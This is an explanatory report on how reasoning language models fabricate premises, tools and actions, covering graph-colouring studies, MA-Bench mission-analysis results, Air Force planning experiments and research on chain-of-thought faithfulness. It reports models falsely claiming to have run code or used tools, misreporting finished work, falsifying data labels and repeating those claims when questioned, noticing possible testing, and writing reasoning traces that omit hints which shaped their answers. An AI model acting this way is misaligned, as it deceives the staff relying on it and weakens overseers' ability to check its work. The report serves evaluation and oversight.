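Zhao and colleagues found on FRAMES that reasoning helps models combine facts, but even with reasoning on, all five models still got about a third of the questions wrong. Yu and colleagues describe a comparison in which one Qwen3 model answered the same questions with thinking on and off. With thinking on, its total score rose, but some of its correct answers became wrong. The prompts and text-generation settings also differed between the two modes, so thinking may not have caused every change. A staff that runs a question both ways and gets different answers should check the sources rather than assume that the longer answer is better.

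There is good reason to expect reasoning to reduce certain analytic errors. Hu and colleagues cite research that links successful reasoning to four habits: checking results, backing out of a failed approach, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the desired result. Suppose one report puts an enemy battalion in a town at noon and another puts it 80 kilometres away at 12:30. A model that works out the battalion's speed as an intermediate goal gets 160 kilometres an hour, revealing a contradiction that a quick summary would miss. The same habits should catch a slip in multiplication or a conclusion that skips a necessary step. Training on checkable answers encourages these habits because a model that makes such an error usually loses the reward.

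Reasoning models offer less protection against a false premise than against an obvious contradiction. Some studies in Hu and colleagues' survey find that these models do better mainly because they try more varied routes to a solution, not because each step is more accurate. Others find that models mostly confirm their answers when they reflect on them. A model may abandon a route that leads to an obvious contradiction, but an invented figure that produces a tidy answer gives it no reason to try another.

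### Invented constraints in a complete problem

Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, found such false premises in graph-colouring problems that supplied every fact the models needed. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines called edges, and the task is to give each point one of a few colours so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. A signals staff solves the same problem when it assigns radio frequencies, since units close enough to interfere with each other need different frequencies.

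The main test used 500 random graphs, each with eight points and four available colours, and 306 of them had a solution. Each prompt listed all the edges and asked for a colouring or the answer "Impossible". Heyman and Zylberberg gave every graph to six models from late 2024 and early 2025, five times as a mathematics problem and five times as a puzzle about friends who refuse to wear the same colour of shirt. In their earlier work on graph colouring, reasoning models had done much better than models that answer directly.

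Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on more than 10 percent of the solvable graphs in the mathematical version and more than 20 percent in the version about friends. At high effort, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini Beta made no errors in the mathematical version, and 2 and 5 errors respectively in 2,500 attempts at the version about friends. For almost every model, the most common error was to label a solvable graph impossible.

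Many of these answers relied on an edge that was not in the prompt, which could explain the errors. Each added edge is another constraint, and enough constraints make a graph impossible to colour. Heyman and Zylberberg therefore checked whether "Impossible" would have been correct if the invented edges had been real. It would have been correct in 33 of DeepSeek-R1's 39 false "Impossible" answers to the mathematical version and in 15 of Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview's 16 to the version about friends. For Grok 3 Mini Beta at low effort, the figure was only 17 of 143 in the mathematical version, so most of its errors had some other cause.

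A model's text may not reflect how it reached its answer, so Heyman and Zylberberg also ran a test that used only the final answers. The models invented some edges much more often than others, and the most common was usually the edge between the two highest-numbered points. The researchers built 400 solvable graphs with many edges, and another 400 that lacked this edge and would have become unsolvable if it were added. Almost every model made more errors on the second 400, although both sets had the same numbers of edges. A separate check on o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 makes it less likely that the second set was simply harder to colour, because among graphs with equal numbers of edges, these models tended to make fewer errors on the ones that should have been harder.

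More reasoning effort greatly reduced the errors but did not remove their cause. On larger graphs with 12 points and six colours, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini Beta at high effort were wrong at most a few percent of the time. Most of their false "Impossible" answers again contained an invented edge that, if real, would have made the answer correct. The exception was Grok on the mathematical version of the problem, where 9 of its 24 false answers contained one.

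Heyman and Zylberberg suspect that the models mix up facts in the prompt with claims in their own unfinished reasoning. They tested only one type of problem, and their search for invented edges probably missed some. They did not look for edges that the models overlooked, which would correspond to omissions in a brief.

Models invented edges before reasoning training became common. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4, a direct model, had to check finished graph colourings. It typically claimed that two points of the same colour were connected when no edge joined them, but it never invented a point. The equivalent in an intelligence brief would be a false command relationship between two real brigades, which is harder to notice than a brigade that does not exist. Reasoning training therefore did not create this fault, but as models make fewer errors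 of logic, invented premises can account for a larger share of the remaining errors.

### Invented tools and actions

A model can also invent an account of how it obtained a fact. Chowdhury and colleagues at the research laboratory Transluce reported in *Investigating truthfulness in a prerelease o3 model* (2025) that o3 claimed actions it had not taken, such as running code when it had no tool to do so. Such a claim does more damage than a wrong number alone, because a reader who believes a program produced the number has less reason to recalculate it.

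Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, tested whether reasoning makes models more likely to use tools they do not have. They chose 296 tools, such as one that looks up a restaurant's address, and wrote requests that a model could fulfil only with the right tool. In one version of the test, the model had no tools, and in the other it had one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both, the right response was to admit that it could not help. Another language model judged whether each response made up a tool or misused the irrelevant one. The table gives the percentage of responses that did either.

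| Comparison | No tools | One irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 34.8 → 74.3 | 54.7 → 78.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.5 → 96.3 | 99.7 → 100 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off → on | 4.1 → 5.4 | 36.2 → 56.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 5.1 → 8.8 | 46.6 → 50.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → same model trained to use tools without reasoning | 34.8 → 41.4 | 54.7 → 63.6 |
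| Qwen2.5-7B → same model trained to reason, then use tools | 34.8 → 90.2 | 54.7 → 100 |

Every rate rose, but the evidence is much stronger for reasoning training than for switching reasoning on. With 296 requests in each test, Qwen3-8B's increase from 4.1 to 5.4 percent is a difference of four responses. For that model, only the increase with an irrelevant tool is clearly too large to be chance.

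The last two rows come from the most careful comparison. Yin and colleagues trained the same model twice by reinforcement learning, with identical data, rewards and settings, but required it to write out its reasoning in only one run. They conclude that the reasoning step, rather than reinforcement learning in general, is most closely associated with the increase. However, the model that reasoned also learned far more from the training. Its tool-use score rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the other model's reached only 0.28. A model whose training has reinforced tool use more strongly may use tools more readily, whether or not it reasons. Comparing the two models at equal skill would separate these explanations.

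Training on tools cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the rates also rose when Yin and colleagues trained the model only on school mathematics problems. Ordinary mathematics problems supply all the necessary numbers, so that training never required the model to recognize that it lacked something it needed.

Telling the model not to use tools it had not been given barely helped, reducing the rate with no tools from 90.2 to 87.5 percent. Further training on pairs of honest and fabricated responses lowered the rate to 55.8 percent, but the model's score for using real tools fell from 0.45 to 0.34. The tests used small models and single requests, so the percentages are weak evidence about a commercial system. But the situation is common enough in staff work. An analyst might ask a chatbot on a closed network to check a unit in the order-of-battle database, not knowing that the chatbot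 has no connection to it. If the model invents both the search and the result, the analyst receives an answer that looks like a real record.

The fault is less common in the newer GPT-6 Astra but has not disappeared. For the Astra card, OpenAI chose coding tasks likely to draw out false reports of finished work, checks or access to tools. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work four times as often as Astra. In another test, the models needed web search but the tool was unavailable, and Sol failed to mention this in its final message ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran these tests without the standing instructions that its products use to discourage such behaviour, so users of those products should see fewer false reports.

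The improvement is smaller on more realistic work. OpenAI had both models redo the final stage of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and used an automated monitor to look for misbehaviour. The monitor raised minor flags on 13.6 percent of the tasks for Astra and 19.5 percent for Sol. Minor flags cover more than fabrication, but OpenAI gives overstated confidence and false claims of success as typical examples.

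Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found a larger difference in a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When questioned afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims. Astra also often wrote in its reasoning that it might be being tested, and did so in about half of all samples at maximum effort. Apollo therefore considers Astra's low falsification rate weak evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

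These tests cover tools, data and reports of finished work, so they don't establish whether Astra would still invent an edge in a graph or a figure in a packet.

### A convoy that arrives on time because of an invented figure

A hypothetical planning problem shows how a plan can contain a fabrication even when the reasoning is correct. A convoy of 120 vehicles leaves its assembly area at 18:00 and drives 40 kilometres to a river at 20 kilometres an hour. It then crosses a single-lane bridge, where the vehicles arrive faster than they can cross. The whole convoy must be across by 23:00. The engineers' report gives the bridge's load limit as 60 tonnes, which is enough for every vehicle, but no document gives the number of vehicles that can cross per hour.

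The staff asks a reasoning model whether the convoy will cross the river in time. In its trace, the model writes that the engineers rate the bridge at 60 vehicles an hour. It calculates that the first vehicle will reach the river after two hours, at 20:00, and that the 120 vehicles will need another two hours to cross. It answers that the last vehicle will be across at 22:00, with an hour to spare. The calculations are correct, and each conclusion follows from the figures before it. Only the crossing rate is invented, and the staff could try several ways to detect the invention.

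| Check | Does it catch the invented rate? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate every figure | No | The arithmetic is correct |
| Ask whether each step follows from earlier ones | No | The inferences are valid |
| Compare the answer with the trace | No | Both give 22:00 |
| Ask the model to reread its work | Sometimes | It may accept its own figure |
| Run the model several times | Sometimes | The rate may change from run to run |
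| Search the packet for "60" | Not reliably | The search finds the load limit |
| Find the passage that supports each input | Yes | No passage gives a crossing rate |

Repeated runs can mislead a staff that compares only the conclusions. If the model invents rates of 50, 60 and 80 vehicles an hour in three runs, the convoy finishes at 22:24, 22:00 or 21:30. The model concludes each time that the convoy will be on time, which looks like confirmation. Comparing the rates would reveal that the model has no source for them.

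The search for "60" doesn't catch the error because the number does appear in the engineers' report, where it measures something else. An endnote to that report would have the same weakness, because a reader who confirmed only that the report exists, or that it contains the number, would approve the claim. The checker has to read the passage to see whether it gives a crossing rate.

Checking every input this way takes time, so it helps to know which ones could change the answer. With an unknown rate of *r* vehicles an hour, the convoy is on time if

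$$18{:}00 + \frac{40}{20}\text{ h} + \frac{120}{r}\text{ h} \le 23{:}00 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad r \ge 40$$

This calculation shows that the plan fails if fewer than 40 vehicles can cross in an hour, but not that the model invented the rate. If the engineers then measure a rate of 30, the last vehicle crosses at midnight, an hour late.

The model could have used the same figure honestly by writing "assuming 60 vehicles an hour, which no document confirms". The staff would then have known to ask the engineers. OpenAI claims that Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. Here the model should ask, because the crossing rate determines whether the convoy arrives on time. Staff can make the model less likely to invent a figure without saying so by requiring it to list each input with its supporting passage before it calculates, and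 then checking that list.

Once the staff has found the fault, the repair depends on its type. Yu and colleagues explain that the checker must return to the sources if a premise is unsupported, but correct the step itself if an inference is invalid. If the packet had given a rate of 60 and the model had divided 120 by 60 and got 3, the staff could correct the division without calling the engineers. In either case, the staff must also redo every result that depended on the error. If the air defence plan ends its cover at 22:30 because the convoy was due across at 22:00, correcting the crossing time alone would leave the last vehicles on the bridge without protection.

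## A military test: mission analysis from a staff packet

A mission analysis can't be checked by calculation, unlike the time at which a convoy will clear a bridge. Two sound briefs on the same crisis can differ in wording, order and emphasis. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues therefore had planning experts list, for each of ten invented crises, the conclusions a competent staff would have to reach and the mistakes it should avoid. They published the resulting test, MA-Bench, in October 2026 with results for twenty models.

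Three of the four researchers work for Scale AI and the fourth for Data Machines. Scale AI sells AI products and services to the US military, so it has a commercial interest in how armed forces test and buy such tools. The researchers released the packets, requirements, briefs and verdicts, so outsiders can check the results.

### What the models had to do

In the Gulf Guardian scenario, the US president declares a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast to protect civilians after Russia and China veto a United Nations resolution. The packet also tells the staff to prepare plans for regime change, though nobody has yet approved carrying them out. A sound brief keeps the two efforts separate, because mixing them would support the accusation that the United States is really planning an invasion.

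A model receives a packet of ten to twelve documents, such as intelligence summaries, lists of each side's forces, legal annexes and the commander's guidance. The packets range from about 36,000 characters to about 243,000, roughly the length of a short book. Some reports are marked as unconfirmed, and some figures disagree with each other. The model's brief earns marks for recognising these limits.

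Under the instructions, the model must work only from the documents, cite one for each determination, and either report a gap or fill it with a labelled assumption. Any fabrication in the briefs therefore violates an explicit instruction. Each brief must cover twelve parts of mission analysis in at most 3,000 words, and the testers discard any text over the limit.

The experts wrote 1,257 yes-or-no requirements. Of these, 1,100 are positive and describe something the brief should contain, such as the declaration of the no-fly zone. The other 157 are negative and describe specific mistakes, or wrong moves. In the Jagged Anvil scenario, for example, the intelligence summary names an Iranian proxy as responsible, but with only moderate confidence. Reporting this as confirmed in the brief is a wrong move.

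A language model judge, GPT-5.6 at high reasoning effort, grades every brief. It has the correct answer for each requirement but not the packet.

### How a wrong move affects the score

A positive requirement is worth 9, 5 or 2 points, depending on its importance. A wrong move costs 5 points, or 9 if the experts consider it critical. With *P* as the set of positive requirements, *N* as the set of negative ones and *w* as the weight of each, the score is

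$$S = \frac{\sum_{i \in P} w_i\,[i \text{ met}] \;-\; \sum_{j \in N} |w_j|\,[j \text{ committed}]}{\sum_{i \in P} w_i}$$

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if false. A perfect brief scores 1, and a brief with more wrong moves than merits can score below zero.

Suppose a short list has five positive requirements worth 9, 9, 5, 5 and 2 points, or 30 in total. A brief that meets one requirement of each weight earns 16 of the 30 points, a score of 0.53. If it also reports the proxy's responsibility as confirmed, it loses 9 points and its score falls to 0.23.

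The same mistake lowers the score far less in the real lists, which are much longer. Their positive requirements are worth about 720 points per scenario on average, so one critical wrong move lowers the score by little more than 0.01. A brief containing every listed wrong move would lose only about 0.15. The score therefore mostly measures completeness, and a staff worried about fabrication should look at the number of wrong moves separately.

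### What the models left out and what they got wrong

The table shows the six highest-scoring models and two from near the bottom. Under "All items right," each wrong move that the brief avoided counts as a right item.

| Model | Score | All items right | Positive requirements met | Wrong moves per brief | Critical wrong moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.574 | 62% | 59% | 3.5 | 1.8 |
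| Grok 4.6 | 0.540 | 58% | 55% | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.514 | 56% | 53% | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.505 | 56% | 52% | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.485 | 53% | 49% | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.481 | 53% | 51% | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.340 | 41% | 36% | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.302 | 38% | 32% | 4.5 | 2.1 |

With only ten scenarios, each score is uncertain by about 0.08 either way, so the scores can't separate models that are close together. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same score, but the test still showed a difference in their errors, with Kimi K3 making five wrong moves per brief and Astra making three.

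Results also depended on how much the model had to work out. In 540 briefs, sixteen of the models met 58 percent of positive requirements when one document stated the answer, 49 percent when the answer combined several facts, and 33 percent when they had to infer it. They did best on the limits that higher headquarters imposed, meeting 72 percent of those requirements. They met only 31 percent of the requirements on what the commander still needs to learn before deciding.

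Two examples of misses come from Claude Opus 5's first brief on Gulf Guardian. The packet names seven partner governments in one table. The brief cites that part of the packet three times but refers only to "willing regional partners", so staff who had to call the embassies would not know which ones to call. The citations are genuine, and a reader who checked them would find nothing wrong. The brief also lists the Cuban regime's vulnerabilities in one section and calls for publishing evidence of the killings in another, but it never explains how protecting civilians would weaken the regime, although it contains the facts needed to infer this.

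An average brief missed 59 of its 110 or so positive requirements. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues classified these misses by searching for keywords in the judge's explanations:

| Reason for the miss | Share of misses | Number per brief |
|---|---|---|
| Left out entirely | 60% | 36 |
| Incomplete, or in the wrong section | 11% | 6 |
| Incorrect or unsupported | 1.6% | 1 |
| Not classified | 28% | 16 |

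Omission is clearly the most common failure. The figure for incorrect or unsupported content is less certain, because it would nearly triple if even a tenth of the unclassified misses belonged in that category. Some omissions result from the word limit, which cut short 27 of Claude Opus 5's 30 briefs. But GPT-6 Astra never reached the limit and still missed about half of the positive requirements.

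The results for the negative requirements are less reassuring. Models made 27 percent of the wrong moves that the experts had listed, or about four per brief. They made them more often when a single document contained the warning (35 percent) than when the planner had to infer it (21 percent). Excluding one part of the brief that had only a single negative requirement, the rate was highest in the list of known facts, at 44 percent. A typical error there is treating an unconfirmed report as fact. That figure rests on only 13 different requirements, but the fault is serious because a staff relies on the list in every later step.

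The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The 1.6 percent figure concerns why required content was missing, while the 27 percent figure is how often a brief made a mistake that the experts had anticipated. Neither figure measures the share of a brief's statements that are false. Not all of these mistakes are fabrications, since some break a rule in the packet, such as a limit on what the force may do.

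### How reliable the grading is

Four planners with credentials in joint military education graded 190 items from ten briefs, using the same information as the judge. They split evenly on 26 items. On the other 164, the judge agreed with the majority 78 percent of the time.

Kappa is a statistic that corrects such figures for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The judge's kappa with the majority was 0.54, while two planners agreed with each other at 0.43 on average. This comparison favors the judge, because a majority is a steadier standard than one person. When the researchers compared each planner with the majority of the other three, the planners averaged 0.52 and the judge 0.46. The judge is therefore nearly as good as another planner, but the planners often disagreed.

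Agreement was lowest on wrong moves, with a kappa of 0.37 for ordinary ones and 0.21 for critical ones. The published percentages imply that the planners' majority found a wrong move in 7 of 42 cases and the judge in 19. Confusing instructions may explain part of this gap. A brief "passes" a negative item if it makes the mistake, and the researchers later found and corrected 13 negative items with the opposite wording. In the main test, after the correction, the judge found 27 percent of the listed wrong moves, compared with 45 percent in this small sample.

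The grading method may still exaggerate the number of wrong moves. The judge lists only the items a brief fails, and the scoring program treats every other item as passed, so it counts a wrong move as made unless the judge lists it. If the judge omits one by mistake, the program records an error the brief may not have made. The researchers reject malformed replies, but that does not catch a single omitted item.

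The count misses other fabrications entirely, because the judge isn't given the packet and can detect an invented claim only if it bears on one of the listed requirements. If a brief included an invented five-day fuel supply for an enemy brigade and cited a real document by number, the judge would have nothing to check the claim against. The true number of unsupported claims per brief could therefore be higher or lower than four.

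MA-Bench also does not show how models compare with people. A planning team would need a week or more to write one brief, and the researchers had their experts work on the requirements instead. Human planners also leave things out and overstate reports, but nobody has measured how often they would do so on these packets.

Claude Fable 5.1 failed in a different way. Its provider's content filter cut off all five of its briefs on Jagged Anvil and four of five on another scenario, mid-sentence and without a message. The model scored 0.428 with these briefs included and 0.510 with them excluded. A staff would notice that such a brief was incomplete but couldn't tell whether the missing part concerned a gap in the packet or a topic the filter blocked.

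### More thinking and almost the same score

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ran five models at three levels of reasoning effort. Comparing results across those levels gives the test's most direct evidence on whether reasoning helps.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Reasoning tokens, low → high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.459 | 0.485 | 0.467 | 24 → 3,533 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.451 | 0.460 | 0.469 | 170 → 2,442 |
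| GPT-5.4 | 0.391 | 0.370 | 0.415 | 67 → 7,467 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.338 | 0.393 | 0.417 | Not reported |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.367 | 0.371 | 0.362 | 9,742 at high effort |

At low effort, GPT-6 Astra used only 24 reasoning tokens, about one sentence, before writing a brief of some 2,260 words. That is close to answering directly, yet it scored within 0.01 of its high-effort result. It scored slightly lower at high effort than at medium, and chance alone probably does not explain the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 0.009 with each step up in effort, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 did best at high effort and worst at medium, so thinking longer did not steadily improve its score.

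Claude Sonnet 5 gained the most, rising 0.079 from low to high effort, with most of the gain between low and medium. But its briefs also grew from about 1,580 to 2,320 words, so it may have scored better because it covered more. Gemini 3.8 Flash hardly changed. Its briefs all ran past the word limit, and the testers discarded more than a third of what it wrote, which could have hidden some effect of the extra thinking.

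Four of the five models scored higher at high effort than at low, but three of those four gained 0.024 or less. The direction of such small changes depends on the judge. When Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the same briefs, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.03 lower at high effort than at low. The choice of model matters more, since scores in the main test range from 0.30 to 0.57.

These results are fairly good evidence that thinking longer does not make a brief much more complete. One possible reason is that most of the lost marks depend on deciding what a commander needs to know, which a model can't check the way it can check a sum.

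The same results are weak evidence about fabrication. The paper reports only the total score at each effort level, and that score gives little weight to wrong moves. If GPT-6 Astra made six wrong moves per brief instead of three, its score would fall by only about 0.03, and a small gain in coverage would offset that loss. Anyone could count the wrong moves at each effort level from the verdicts that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues released, as Zhao and colleagues did with wrong answers to short factual questions.

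Removing the word limit affected scores more than giving the models more time to reason. Without the limit, GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 0.078, but its briefs were three times as long. The twenty models gained 0.098 on average, and Claude Opus 5 moved from third place to first with 0.699. Longer briefs also give a staff more claims to check against the packet. The judge does not do this check, so the higher scores don't show that the longer briefs are equally well supported.

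MA-Bench also doesn't compare a reasoning model with a version of it trained to answer directly, so it can't show how reasoning training affected the briefs.

### Other military tests

Public tests of this kind are rare. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) is by Park, Shim and Kim, of South Korea's defence ministry, its defence research agency and a university. They found few public evaluations of systems that generate courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses. They attribute this to secrecy and commercial restrictions. They also cite reports that the US military already uses Anthropic's Claude in its Maven Smart System to help analyse intelligence and rank possible targets. Armed forces may have tested such uses in private.

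According to Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, earlier studies mostly examined how models behave, for instance whether they escalate a simulated crisis, rather than whether they do staff work well. One exception is COA-GPT, a 2024 system that generates courses of action from excerpts of doctrine. Its developers judged the plans by the results of simulated battles. That method would not reveal fabrication, because a plan can win even if its written justification contains an invented fact.

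Informal trials are older and weaker evidence. Johansson and Riihonen gave Copilot a handbook and a mission report to summarise and thought it did well, but they did not score the summaries. When they repeated a conversation about military uses on another day, Copilot's suggestions changed for no apparent reason. They considered this inconsistency a serious obstacle to military use.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

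The US Air Force has compared software with people directly in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Teams from industry and one from the Air Force build planning tools in about two weeks, and military operators try them in simulated combat in Las Vegas. The planning problems are faster and narrower than mission analysis. A typical one is to choose an aircraft and a weapon for a given target, or to move aircraft whose base has been damaged.

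The first experiment, in April 2025, tested tools that help staff decide what actions are possible against a target or other object. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes these tools as "agentic AI", meaning software that carries out several steps on its own. The Air Force said the tools made decisions seven times faster, with no more mistakes than people made.

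The second, in the summer of 2025, concerned matching weapons to targets. The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), reports that the tools' accuracy was "on par" with that of people, and that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. One tool's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time, and a single change to its algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. At a 70 percent rate, 6,000 solutions would include about 1,800 invalid ones, far more than a crew could review in that hour.

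Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, was more cautious than the official account. He told reporters that a tool produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. But not all of the tool's plans were workable, he said. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he calls the errors subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example of a tool that proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor when cloud would have blocked the sensor's view.

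The tool in this example omitted the weather from its plan but invented nothing, so "hallucination," the headline's word for such errors, does not fit.

### A 97 percent success rate with no reported hallucinations

*Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article by Henley, reports that in the third experiment, in September 2025, 97 percent of the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid. For people, the figure was 48 percent, and they took about 19 minutes. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said his team observed no hallucinations.

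These figures compare the best of several tools with people's typical performance. The Air Force has not published the other tools' results, how many plans it assessed, or how assessors decided whether a plan was valid. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, said some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" that were a good place to start but needed more work.

The conditions also favoured the software, as Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the operators unfamiliar problems under time pressure, so 48 percent does not measure their normal work. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents, and people forgot or misremembered some of what they had read. The company behind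 the best tool had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a usable form beforehand. A staff in a real crisis would have to do that preparation itself or accept a lower success rate.

The prepared data may also partly explain the absence of hallucinations. A tool that chooses from a table of verified missile ranges has little need to make one up. Models tested on MA-Bench get far less help, because they have to extract facts from long documents that contain doubtful reports.

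The claim of no hallucinations is hard to interpret for another reason. Henley defines a hallucination as an incorrect or irrelevant output. By that definition, at least some of the best tool's invalid plans, 3 percent of the total, should probably count. The organisers evidently counted something narrower, but they don't say what. They also didn't properly test the tools on weather, which had caused trouble in the second experiment. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

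None of these accounts establishes whether the tools used reasoning models. Ohlund mentioned the risks of large language models, which suggests that some tools may have included one, but the Air Force has not named the models or described their settings. He says in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* that the Air Force specified the problem and the expected outputs and left the design to industry. Some tools might have relied on conventional route-planning or optimisation software, which does not fabricate text. The experiments show that software can quickly produce usable tactical plans under favourable conditions, but they provide no evidence on whether reasoning makes fabrication more or less likely.

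### Chaining several tools together

In a May 2026 experiment, the Air Force linked tools that identified possible targets and other objects, tools that matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and tools that generated courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports faster decisions but no error counts, and Ohlund said analysis of the data was still under way. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes another experiment in July 2026 and also gives no figures for errors or valid plans.

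Those figures matter more once the tools are linked, because errors can build up as they do in a long reasoning trace. If three tools were each right 97 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right in only about 91 percent of cases. A false identification at the start would be particularly hard to notice at the end, because the operator would see a sensible plan for attacking something that was not there.

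The operators may also have less time to look for such errors. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager who took part in May, told the Air Force that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could complete five or six in that time with the tool. That is roughly ten minutes each, including any time spent checking where the tool's answer came from.

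## Experiments on whether the displayed reasoning explains the answer

An operator with ten minutes for a tasking may not have time to check a tool's answer against its sources. Reading the model's trace may be quicker, but it is a useful check only if the trace is faithful, which reading alone can't establish. Yu and colleagues point out that researchers can learn what determined an answer only by changing something and seeing whether the answer changes. Some experiments change the question, and others change a step in the reasoning.

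### Planting a cue in the question

The researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a cue that points to an option the model didn't choose, such as a note that a professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the cue probably caused the switch, and a full account of the reasoning would mention the cue.

The disclosure rate is the share of switched answers whose trace mentions the cue. If a cue changes 60 answers out of 200, and 15 of those 60 traces mention it, the disclosure rate is 25 percent. The other 140 questions don't count, because the cue had no visible effect on them. Some answers would change between two runs anyway, so the researcher also has to repeat the questions without the cue.

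Turpin, Michael and colleagues established this design in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They prompted models that normally answer directly to write out their steps. The prompts included cues, such as a remark suggesting an answer or a set of worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The cues shifted the models' answers, but the written explanations almost never mentioned the cues and gave other reasons for the suggested option.

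Those models are long out of date, and reasoning models do better. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) compared Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek reasoning models with seven direct models. The direct models rarely mentioned the cue, while the reasoning models did so more often, at rates that varied widely with the type of cue.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, published later that year, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic planted several kinds of hint and found that the models still left most of them unmentioned. Average disclosure rates were 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

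At rates like these, a trace that doesn't mention an influence is weak evidence that the influence was absent. Suppose a remark in the staff's request determines the conclusion of 20 of every 100 briefs, and the trace mentions the remark in a quarter of those 20. That leaves 95 briefs whose traces don't mention the remark, and it determined the conclusion of 15 of them. For those 95, an analyst's estimate that the remark determined the conclusion should fall only from 20 percent to about 16 percent.

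Asking the model may not help either. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in a question, although hints had demonstrably affected their answers.

The length of a trace doesn't reliably show whether the model has left out a cue. For each question, Chua and Evans compared a response that mentioned the cue with one that didn't. The response that left it out was shorter in 69 percent of pairs for Gemini, 73 percent for DeepSeek and 82 percent for Qwen. Anthropic, by contrast, found that traces were longer on average when the model left out the hint. Training that rewards brevity may still make disclosure rarer. Yu and colleagues cite Little's 2026 paper *Length Penalties Make Chain-of-Thought Less Monitorable*, in which such training removed useful signs from the trace with little loss of accuracy.

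However, a low disclosure rate doesn't make the rest of a trace false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a commander's remark leads a model to give more weight to a report on enemy artillery, and that report decides the answer. A trace that discusses only the artillery is incomplete, but it describes part of how the model reached its answer. The analyst would still want to know about the remark, because without it the model might have reached a different conclusion from the same packet.

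### Contradictions without a planted cue

Planted cues are artificial, so a model might explain its answers more accurately on ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking models in one conversation whether X is larger than Y, and in another whether Y is larger than X. Answering "yes" to both must be wrong at least once, yet models sometimes did so and wrote a coherent argument each time. The researchers call this implicit post-hoc rationalisation, because the model appears to favour an answer and then find reasons for it.

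A staff can use the same method by asking whether the enemy's northern depot is closer to the river than the southern one, then asking in a new conversation whether the southern depot is closer. Two "yes" answers would show that at least one of the explanations is worthless, even if both look convincing. Consistent answers would prove much less, because the model could be relying on the same invented distance both times.

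Hu and colleagues conclude from this work and the planted-cue studies that explanations from reasoning models are more faithful than those from direct models, but still far from perfect. Their January 2026 survey mostly covers models from 2025. Outsiders can't easily repeat the experiments on many newer commercial models, because the providers don't show the full trace.

Automatic measures of unfaithfulness also work less well on wrong answers, where an analyst most needs them, than on correct ones. Yu and colleagues cite this finding from *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026).

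### Editing a step and watching the answer

In the other design, the question stays the same, but a researcher stops the model partway through its reasoning, changes a step, and lets it continue from the altered text. The answer should change if it depended on that step. Lanham, Chen and colleagues used tests of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023).

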